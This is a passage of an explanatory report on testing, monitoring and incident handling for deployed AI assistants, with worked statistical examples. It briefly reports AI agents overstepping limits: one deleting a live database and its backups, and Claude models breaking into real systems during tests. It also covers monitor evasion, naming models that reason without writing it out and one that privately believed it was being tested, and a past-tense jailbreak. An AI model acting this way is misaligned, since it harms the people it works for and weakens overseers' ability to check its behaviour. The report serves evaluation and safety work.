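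An average score would miss the routing error because few requests were misrouted. Suppose that 5% of ordinary replies and 25% of misrouted ones were wrong (both figures are invented). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise from 5% to 5.16%, and detecting that would take about 300,000 graded replies in each group. Comparing the two kinds of server would take only about 50 replies from each. Even a small deployer can break down its results by server, language or type of request. Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, and that it had developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

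It had similar trouble in 2026 with its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Start | End | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | 26 March | 10 April | No fault in code reviews or automated tests |
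| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

In the first case, the tests showed the drawback, but Anthropic misjudged what users would prefer. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made the software do so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A test without an hour's pause would never trigger the bug. Staff who used the tool didn't notice it either, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. The shop should therefore test the version that customers use, and include chats that a customer returns to the next day.

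The third change reached users because the original tests were too narrow. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from, say, 80% to 77%, a tester would need up to about 2,900 cases per version, more than most deployers have, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests after every change to Claude Code's instructions. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change has to run for some time before the rollout continues. InfoQ (2026) reports that users complained the company's account doesn't address how often Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model. One of them warned that in automated work, a loss of quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later. Fortune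 (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

Both companies published these accounts after public complaints. The accounts are good evidence of how release checks can fail, but they can't show how many bad updates the same checks stopped.

### Releases without human approval

Some firms let AI agents change live software without human approval if the change passes automated tests. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allow this for certain changes or are building systems to allow it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares this with 75% in July.

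The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives results for an earlier round, which Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* dates to June. The June figures include respondents without agents, so the table shows the August figures both with and without them.

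| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan it, among organisations with agents | Not given | 75% | 56% |
| Allow or plan it, among all respondents | 66% | Not given | 47% |
| Already allow it, among all respondents | 34% | Not given | 27% |

In August, 16% of respondents had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. If the share was the same in July, about 91 remain. For random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be

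$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{91}+\frac{0.56\times0.44}{118}}\approx 0.13$$

so the fall of 19 points could really be anything from 6 to 32. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

But each month's respondents were a separate group of readers and panel members who chose to take part, not a random sample. Plumb points out that 53% of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI, up from 44% in July. That difference can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than average to skip human approval in both months (88% in July and 61% in August). A larger share of them should have raised the August figure.

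In the same surveys, the share of companies using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so August's survey probably reached different kinds of firms. Plumb calls the fall "a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations", but the surveys didn't follow the same organisations from July to August. The one-month fall is too little evidence to conclude that companies have become more cautious.

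Practice appears to have changed even less. The share of all respondents who already allow such releases fell by 7 points between June and August, which is within the margin of error. The share planning to allow them fell more, from 33% to 20%, and plans are easier to change than working systems.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of business leaders would let agents change live systems on their own "with safeguards". Nearly anyone can agree to that, since respondents can imagine whatever safeguards they like. VentureBeat, by contrast, asked specifically about releases that no person reviews.

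Among August's respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least one agent or feature had passed its tests in the past year and then caused a failure that customers saw. This is a share of respondents, not of releases, so a firm with one bad release in a hundred counts the same as a firm whose only release went wrong. Still, it supports keeping human approval for changes that could cost customers money, and letting automated tests approve only changes that the shop can easily reverse.

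## Finding failures after release

Some failures get past every check before release, so the shop has to keep looking for them once its assistant is live.

### Where the evidence comes from

The shop's main record is the trace of each conversation, which should include the documents the assistant looked up and the versions of the model and instructions it used. If the shop keeps only the messages, staff can see that a customer got the wrong return deadline, but not whether the assistant misread the policy or read an old copy.

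| Evidence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored traces | Anything the software recorded, once someone searches for it | Whatever the software didn't record |
| Random samples, graded by people or an AI judge | Common failures, including unexpected ones | Rare failures |
| Automatic flags | Known kinds of failure, in every conversation | New kinds of failure |
| Drift measures | Changes that affect many conversations | Faults present from the first day |
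| User complaints | Errors that customers notice and lose by | Errors that customers believe or profit from |
| Incident reports from staff and other firms | Serious failures, often with their causes | Near misses, and failures that firms keep quiet |

Evidence gathered after release can arrive too late to prevent harm. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. A trace of the agent's actions helps explain such an accident, but preventing it requires blocking the tool call before it runs.

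Customers report some kinds of errors more than others. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably write in, while one who receives too much probably won't. The shop can find overpayments by comparing refunds with orders. It can also ask 200 random customers a week later whether the assistant solved their problem, which reaches some people who would never complain. A "this answer is wrong" button is also useful if it attaches the trace to the customer's report.

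Developers often neglect complaints, and some of those whom Gao and colleagues interviewed don't consider collecting feedback part of their job. Interviewees also said they lack good methods for monitoring and maintenance. Low stakes may be another reason, since only 2 of the 16 interviewees worked on safety-critical software. If nobody sees feedback as their job, a team can make one person responsible for reading complaints every week and turning them into test cases.

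### What reviewers may read

Customers type addresses, payment details and sometimes medical information into chats. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a firm to have a lawful basis for using personal data, use only what it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. The shop might therefore let only a few trained reviewers see full traces, replace names and addresses with placeholders, and delete traces after 30 days.

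Protections like these also hide some failures, as Anthropic's engineers found with Claude in 2025. If software replaces every address with the same placeholder, a reviewer can't see that the assistant gave one customer another customer's address. Numbered placeholders ("address 1", "address 2") make the difference visible. If a customer complains in week six, the shop will already have deleted the trace, so it may need to keep flagged conversations longer. It could ask customers for permission to read their chats, but those who agree may have different problems from those who refuse.

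An AI judge can check every conversation, while reviewers open the ones it flags and a small random sample. This is a better compromise than showing staff only the totals, because they could not check the judge's verdicts from totals alone, and running the judge would still count as processing personal data under the GDPR.

### Searching for a rare failure

Suppose a much larger retailer's assistant has 100,000 conversations a day. If it shows a customer someone else's order in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, it fails this way 10 times a day.

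If a model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, reviewers who read a random 1% of its 100,000 daily conversations will find a failure about once every ten days. The chance that they find none in 30 days is $0.9999^{30{,}000}$, or about 5%.

An automatic flag can check all 100,000 conversations. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, its daily results would be:

$$0.80\times10=8\ \text{real failures}$$

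$$0.01\times99{,}990\approx1{,}000\ \text{false alarms}$$

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. At three minutes each, people would need about 50 hours to read the conversations flagged in one day.

Staged review reduces this work by putting a slower, more accurate check between the flag and the people. Suppose an AI judge reads each flagged trace alongside the order records, and that on these conversations its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%:

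| Stage | Conversations a day | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Flagged by the automatic check | 1,008 | 8 |
| Still suspicious after the AI judge | 57 | About 7 |

People can read 57 conversations in about three hours, but the retailer then catches 72% of failures instead of 80%. The retailer has to measure the judge's error rates on flagged conversations rather than ordinary ones.

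The automatic check still misses two failures a day. A daily random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would include one of them only about once every 50 days. Reviewers can do better if the check scores each conversation. Suppose the 5,000 conversations just below the cutoff contain, on average, 1.5 of the 2 missed failures. Reviewers who read a random 500 of them each day would find a missed failure about once a week. They should still read a few conversations with low scores, since the check may give a new kind of failure a low score.

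Staff can also plant invented conversations that contain known failures and count how many reach a reviewer. This tests the whole process, including whether tired reviewers overlook failures, but only for the kinds that someone thought to invent.

Once a person confirms one failure, a more exact check is often possible. In this case, code can compare the account used to ask the question with the account the order belongs to. The same code can search all the stored traces for earlier cases and block new ones before the customer sees them.

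The smaller shop, with 10,000 conversations a month, would have only one such failure a month. Random sampling is almost useless for finding it, so the shop should first put exact checks on payments and access to orders, and use its sample to look for common mistakes.

### Detecting drift

An assistant can get worse over time even if the shop changes nothing. The inputs may change, as when a courier starts sending delivery dates in a different format. The users may change, perhaps because an advertisement attracts customers who have never returned anything online. Or the supplier may update the model, as probably happened at many of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored.

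A common measure of changed inputs or users is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether applicants for credit still resemble earlier ones. Staff sort conversations from a normal period into groups, then sort a new week's conversations into the same groups. The index is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of conversations in group $i$ during the normal period and $q_i$ is its share in the new week. With invented figures for the shop:

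| Topic | Normal period | New week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Returns | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Product questions | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Delivery problems | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. A value of 0.18 is a reason to look more closely, especially at delivery problems, which contribute about three-quarters of it in the table.

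A shift like this can raise the overall failure rate even if the assistant has not become worse at any topic. If it fails in 8% of conversations about delivery problems and 2% of all others, its overall failure rate rises from 2.6% to 3.5%. Staff who saw only the overall rate might blame the supplier and waste time testing a different model.

The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. With five groups and only 40 conversations in the new week, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about 40% of the time, but with 400 conversations it would almost never do so. The index also doesn't detect changes within a group. If half the questions about returns now concern furniture, which has its own return policy, the share of questions about returns may stay at 25%.

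Counting a model's outputs can reveal some faults faster. When the kidney model in Toronto received PNG images instead of JPEGs, it flagged every kidney. Even if a model normally flags 60% of scans, the chance of 20 flags in a row is about 1 in 27,000. A count could have exposed the fault after a few dozen scans, before doctors knew which kidneys were blocked.

To detect a supplier's update, the shop can run the same 50 stored questions every night with the same instructions and documents. If the results get clearly worse, the cause is probably the model or the supplier's computers. If the results stay the same while live failures increase, the questions or the customers have probably changed. The shop should also record the model version if the supplier's replies name it, though the model may change without a new name.

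*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that hospitals make too little use of continuous monitoring. It also found that some products performed differently in real use than before approval. The US Food and Drug Administration now lets makers of medical AI plan certain updates in advance, an approach that relies more on checking performance after approval.

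Drift measures track changes over time, so they cannot find a fault that was there from the start. Conteh and colleagues cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's results could have stayed stable for years, so a hospital would have had to compare groups of patients to find the problem.

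### Monitoring a model's internal activity

A developer can also watch what happens inside its model during live use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that read only the model's text may be getting less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

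Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It works like this:

1. The tool records the model's activations, a long list of numbers that represents its internal state at one point in a text.
2. A copy of the model turns the numbers into a written description.
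3. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reproduced numbers are close to the original ones.

If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the original numbers. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so some details may be false. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that.

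Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They can still be useful as a second check if they catch failures that other monitors miss.

Suppose the retailer's text-based flag catches 8 of the 10 daily failures and an internal monitor catches 5. Each raises 1,000 false alarms, and the two make mistakes independently. If staff review everything either one flags, they will catch 9 failures but also get about 2,000 false alarms. Reviewing only what both flag would reduce the false alarms to about 10 but catch only 4 failures. The first option makes sense for severe failures, provided a later stage can remove most of the false alarms.

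Internal monitors are better suited to detecting deliberate misconduct than honest mistakes. If the shop's assistant reads an outdated policy and repeats it, its internal activity may look the same as when it gives a correct answer. The shop also can't run such a monitor on a model it rents. A firm that hosts an open-weight model could try, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained versions of the tool for several popular open models.

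### How organisations handle incidents

*The cost of AI failure*, a study by the British standards body BSI, found that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) also gives this figure and adds that only 38% had an AI governance programme. The 75% may be too low, because organisations that don't formally assess how well their AI systems perform may not notice all their failures. BSI (2026) reported in July that 35% of organisations make such assessments.

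Mills, who dates the failure study to October 2026, reports that 47% of businesses have a formal process for managing AI incidents. This figure is doubtful because BSI had already given 47% in July as the share with formal AI governance processes, which is a different measure. In BSI's 2025 survey, 29% had a process for managing AI incidents promptly and a third had one for logging concerns or inaccuracies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. Probably fewer than half of organisations have a formal incident process, but these figures don't establish that the share rose from 29% to 47% in a year. BSI sells training and certification in managing AI, so it benefits if firms worry about such gaps.

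In a German survey reported in dpa-AFX's *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet* (2026), only about one firm in ten had procedures specifically for AI-related security incidents. Some of the others may handle these incidents under their ordinary security procedures, which could work well enough for a stolen password but might not cover how to investigate a manipulated chatbot.

In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives said that at least one AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations in Europe and the Gulf with at least 1,000 employees (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of the affected organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy in response. That is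 a weak measure of how many learned from the incident, because some may have changed their software instead, and a new limit in payment software may prevent more harm than a new policy document.

An incident process should settle who can switch the assistant off, who informs customers and who investigates. The firm shouldn't wait for a full explanation before it acts. A month after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic had already changed some of its practices, though it hadn't finished its detailed analysis and METR's planned independent review was still to come. Anthropic blamed both weak operational security and the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing only the misconfigured test environment would not have changed that behaviour.

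### Turning an incident into a test case

Suppose a customer tells the shop that a promised refund never arrived. The trace shows that the refund tool took too long to respond, and that the assistant then told the customer the money was on its way. Staff could handle it like this:

1. Send all refunds to employees until the fault is fixed.
2. Save the trace and the versions of the model, instructions and tools before the shop's deletion date.
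3. Search other traces for promised refunds without a matching payment, and pay those customers.
4. Find the cause. Here, the instructions never said what to do if the tool didn't confirm a payment.
5. Recreate the conversation in the test environment with an invented customer, and make the test tool time out.
6. Define a pass: the assistant doesn't claim that the refund has gone through, and the test ledger shows no duplicate payment.
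7. Run the case on the old version to check that it reproduces the failure, then on the corrected one.

Step 7 usually takes several runs. If the old version makes the mistake in one run out of five, staff need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They then need about 60 consecutive successful runs of the corrected version to conclude that its failure rate is probably below 5%.

Staff should also test a case in which the tool times out after making the payment. A hasty fix might make the assistant retry whenever it gets no confirmation, and the customer would then receive two refunds. Staff can add both cases to the regression tests and keep a few variations in the hidden set.

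A test that replaces a real customer with an invented one must keep whatever detail triggered the failure. If a refund tool timed out because of an apostrophe in the real customer's surname, the invented customer needs a name like O'Neill to reproduce the fault. A test with a customer called Smith would pass even if the fault remained.

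## How effective the methods are: ratings and measured results

The shop can't afford every method, so it would help to know which ones find the most failures. Surveys have collected the opinions of practitioners and experts. Other studies check whether organisations or products with more testing had fewer incidents. The most direct evidence comes from counting the failures that different methods find in the same system, but few people have published such counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, finds limited evidence that risk management works in practice, partly because companies do too little incident reporting and monitoring.

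### Ratings by practitioners

Few surveys cover how organisations rate the testing methods they use. The clearest example covers one company, Microsoft. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) emailed 12,878 employees who might work on products with a language model, and 182 answered the questions about such products. For each method, respondents could say that they had tried it and would recommend it, had found it somewhat useful, or had not found it useful. The last column is calculated from the other two.

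| Method | Tried it | Found it useful | Useful, as a share of those who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests beyond single components, such as reliability tests | 61.0% | 60.3% | 99% |
| AI judge | 50.6% | 47.3% | 93% |
| Rules that accept a range of correct outputs | 43.3% | 42.6% | 98% |
| Automated tests of the whole system | 38.2% | 37.6% | 98% |
| A/B tests | 36.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Automatic alerts in live use | 36.4% | 34.2% | 94% |
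| Offline evaluation on a schedule | 29.6% | 28.9% | 98% |

A/B tests rank first and AI judges last, but the ranking means little. Judging by the percentages, about 150 people probably rated each method. If so, about five had tried an AI judge and found it useless, and none had found A/B tests useless. Nahar and colleagues report no usefulness ratings for red teaming, which 48% had used.

People can also be satisfied with a method that makes many mistakes. In the same survey, 65.6% agreed that evaluations by language models are unreliable and often need several attempts. They may still like using language models as judges because it saves time. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test how well any of the methods work.

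A rating may also depend on how easily a team can act on the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Some had plenty of test results but couldn't turn them into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. Such a team might rate a test as useless even if it finds every failure.

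Practitioners tend to trust people more than automated checks. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an older survey, mostly of academics, in which 71% trusted manual inspection over automated metrics. Most of the red-teaming practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* also considered human judgement more trustworthy. This trust doesn't show that human judgement is accurate, and the physicians in Feng's study often disagreed with one another about the same answers.

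### Ratings by experts

Two older surveys asked experts about testing and other safety measures. One of them, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), asked 51 experts in spring 2023 what the leading AI companies should do. Red teaming and third-party audits each received 98% agreement. But the respondents agreed with almost everything, with average agreement of 85.2% across all 50 practices and disagreement in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements contributed to this. A statement that companies should do red teaming is easier to agree with when it doesn't specify how much, by whom or at what cost.

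In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four large-scale risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
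|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside review of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% |

The ranges overlap too much to establish a ranking, and with 76 respondents, a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. The answers therefore describe how the measures might work under good conditions. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where they would have been more likely to see how the measures work under ordinary conditions.

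Neither survey measured how many product failures a method finds. An expert can reasonably believe that audits reduce the risk of a biological attack without knowing whether an auditor would notice a wrong refund deadline. The experts may also have had different activities in mind when they rated the same method. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 documents, including both surveys, and found that people use "red teaming" for work by different groups using different methods.

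A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 272 experts, but they rated 24 risks rather than methods of testing.

### Testing and incidents

HackerOne's 2026 survey of security leaders compared organisations with few and many AI systems. Stephens reports that those with around eight to ten systems had considerably more attacks and higher costs than those with around two, even as they used more testing methods. This could look like evidence that testing doesn't work, but a firm with more systems also gives attackers more targets. Take two invented firms:

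| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 2 | 10 |
| Testing methods | 2 | 5 |
| Attacks reported | 4 | 12 |
| Attacks per system | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Firm B reports three times as many attacks, but 40% fewer per system. The lower rate wouldn't prove that its testing works, because its extra systems might be small internal tools that attackers ignore.

HackerOne's survey can't show whether testing succeeds or fails. A firm that monitors its systems will notice, and so report, attacks that another firm misses, and a firm that has just suffered an attack may buy more testing in response. HackerOne also combined attacks and vulnerabilities in one of its main questions, so a firm whose testers find and fix a vulnerability can count as having a problem.

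A large company could use its own products to get better evidence on whether red teaming reduces failures. If it runs 20 similar chatbots, it could choose ten at random for red teaming and compare the number of failures in each group in live use over the next six months. It would have to monitor all 20 equally closely.

In Lu and colleagues' survey, seven of the 27 companies were highly confident that each new version of their product was an improvement. The answer they chose seems to have combined high confidence with having an established evaluation system, so the survey can't show whether one leads to the other. It also can't show that testing leads to better results, because a confident company can be wrong about whether its product improved.

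Recalls of medical devices provide better evidence, because the records are public and researchers can adjust for some differences between products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical field and clearance period.

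Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar difference among 903 devices before they made any adjustments:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but much of that difference may come from the kind of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. The 95% intervals, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%,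 overlap almost completely. Their statistical model is designed to pull uncertain estimates towards zero effect, so it may understate the benefit of a study.

Even a clear association between clinical studies and fewer recalls wouldn't prove that the studies prevent recalls, since a careful manufacturer may both run a study and write better software. A hospital can still prefer products with a published study, because the study is useful to a buyer even if it only indicates a careful manufacturer.

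### Who finds the fault first

Incident records can show which method detected a problem first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, while automated monitors reported the rest. In other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents reported by monitors and 6.6% of those reported by people.

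According to the study, the difference probably arose because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and because engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones designed for other software. Users often noticed invalid outputs that the monitors had missed. A deployer that relies only on server alerts is therefore likely to miss many wrong answers.

The monitors' share of recorded incidents, 61.7%, does not measure their sensitivity. The records omit incidents that nobody noticed, which would make the true sensitivity lower. But a monitor might also have caught some incidents a few minutes after a person reported them, which would make it higher. To tell these late detections from misses, staff would have to record every method that detected an incident, and when.

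Another approach is to run several methods on the same material. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares how well AI agents and a conventional scanner find security flaws in ordinary software. The scanner is sold by Snyk, which also created the benchmark. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 found every flaw on the reference list in 10 of 17 categories, including flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database query. It found none in four other categories, including insecure connections.

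The scanner scores 100% in every category only because its own findings make up the reference list, so the benchmark can't show which method finds more flaws overall. It does show that most of the flaws the model misses are in a few categories, where a second method would help most.

Staff can use planted faults to compare methods as well as to check their live monitoring. The results may be too optimistic, because invented faults can be easier to spot than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that artificial faults hid the reviewers' tendency to miss real bugs. It recommends using real defects where possible. The shop would therefore plant past failures before making up new ones.

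### Why two methods may be little better than one

Suppose a system has 100 faults, and each of two methods misses 30 of them. If the methods make their mistakes independently, the second will miss 30% of the faults that the first missed:

$$0.30\times0.30=0.09$$

Together they miss 9 faults. But if both miss exactly the same 30, using the second method adds nothing. In general, when each method misses 30%, the share that both miss is

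$$0.09+0.21\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 20%, so the second method still catches a third of what the first missed.

Methods that work in different ways are more likely to miss different faults. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation, rather than asking one model repeatedly. The shop could pair an AI judge with code that checks payment records, rather than with a second AI judge.

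Firms can measure what a testing method adds by recording the faults that only it finds. A method that finds 40 faults the existing tests already catch is worth less than one that finds five new ones. Cost and severity also matter, since one of those five might be a payment to the wrong person.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

In practice, nobody knows that a system has 100 faults. The overlap between two teams' findings gives an estimate, as in the bug bounty example. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in the assistant, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults, its 30 findings imply a total of

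$$\frac{40\times30}{12}=100$$

The teams have found $40+30-12=58$ different faults, which leaves about 42 unseen. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use of the method to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to software inspections. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark them and check how many turn up in a second catch.

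The total is very uncertain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives

$$\frac{41\times31}{13}-1\approx97$$

with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129. The number of unseen faults could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 71, even if all the assumptions hold:

- Both teams test the same version, and nobody fixes a fault between the two tests.
- The teams work independently, without sharing hints or dividing up the work.
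- Every fault is equally easy to find.
- Staff correctly recognise when two reports describe the same fault, and all the reported faults are real.

The third assumption is almost never true. Suppose 50 of the 100 faults are easy and 50 are hard, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy fault and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 35 faults, and 18 or 19 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 66 faults, with 15 missed by both teams, but the teams have actually both missed 48 or 49, most of them hard.

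If the teams divide the work, the estimate will be too high instead. When one tests refunds and the other tests deliveries, they will rarely find the same fault, and the formula gives a higher estimate when the overlap is smaller. Mistakes in matching faults also have a large effect. If staff overlook 2 of the 12 duplicates, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120.

A recent experiment tested the method where the right answer was known. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlapping records to estimate how many of an agent's actions the logs had missed, while a separate program kept the true count. The records were two logs and a snapshot of the system's final state. In the main test, interruptions made both logs lose entries at the same time. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two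 logs, it did so in 10. (Theodoro set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their data.)

In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the snapshot couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. A tester therefore can't tell from the estimate alone whether the estimate's assumptions hold, and has to check how the two teams worked. A large estimate is a reason for the shop to keep testing, but a small one is only weak evidence that few faults remain.

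With only one team, the shop can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests this chance as a measure of remaining risk. A common estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 6 kinds of failure each occur only once in 500 conversations, the chance is about $6/500$, or 1.2%. This estimate applies only to conversations like those tested, so it does not cover an attack that nobody has tried.

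Faults found in live use provide a later check on testing. If 14 more are found in the three months after release, testing caught 58 of the 72 known faults, or 81%. The overlap estimate of the total number of faults had implied that testing caught only 58%. Either that total was too high or nobody has yet noticed many of the remaining faults.

### How well tests predict real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that pre-release tests poorly predict how models behave in real use. It calls this the evaluation gap and gives three main reasons for it.

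Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may use a shortcut to find the right answer that wouldn't help it with a real question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. The size of the difference was unpredictable, so a result in one format doesn't reliably predict the result in another.

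Good benchmark scores don't guarantee good results in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical responses.

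Testers can't anticipate every way a system might fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

These are strong reasons not to treat a good score as proof that a product is safe, but weaker reasons to do less testing. Researchers found the warm models' errors by testing them, so a company could have found them before release with the right test questions. Once someone has discovered the past-tense trick, a developer can add it to the test set and check every later version.

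Tests before release are most useful for catching known failures, and they do this cheaply. If the shop spends $20 running its 400 cases before each release, and each known failure that returns costs $500 in refunds and staff time, the tests pay for themselves by preventing one such failure every 25 releases.
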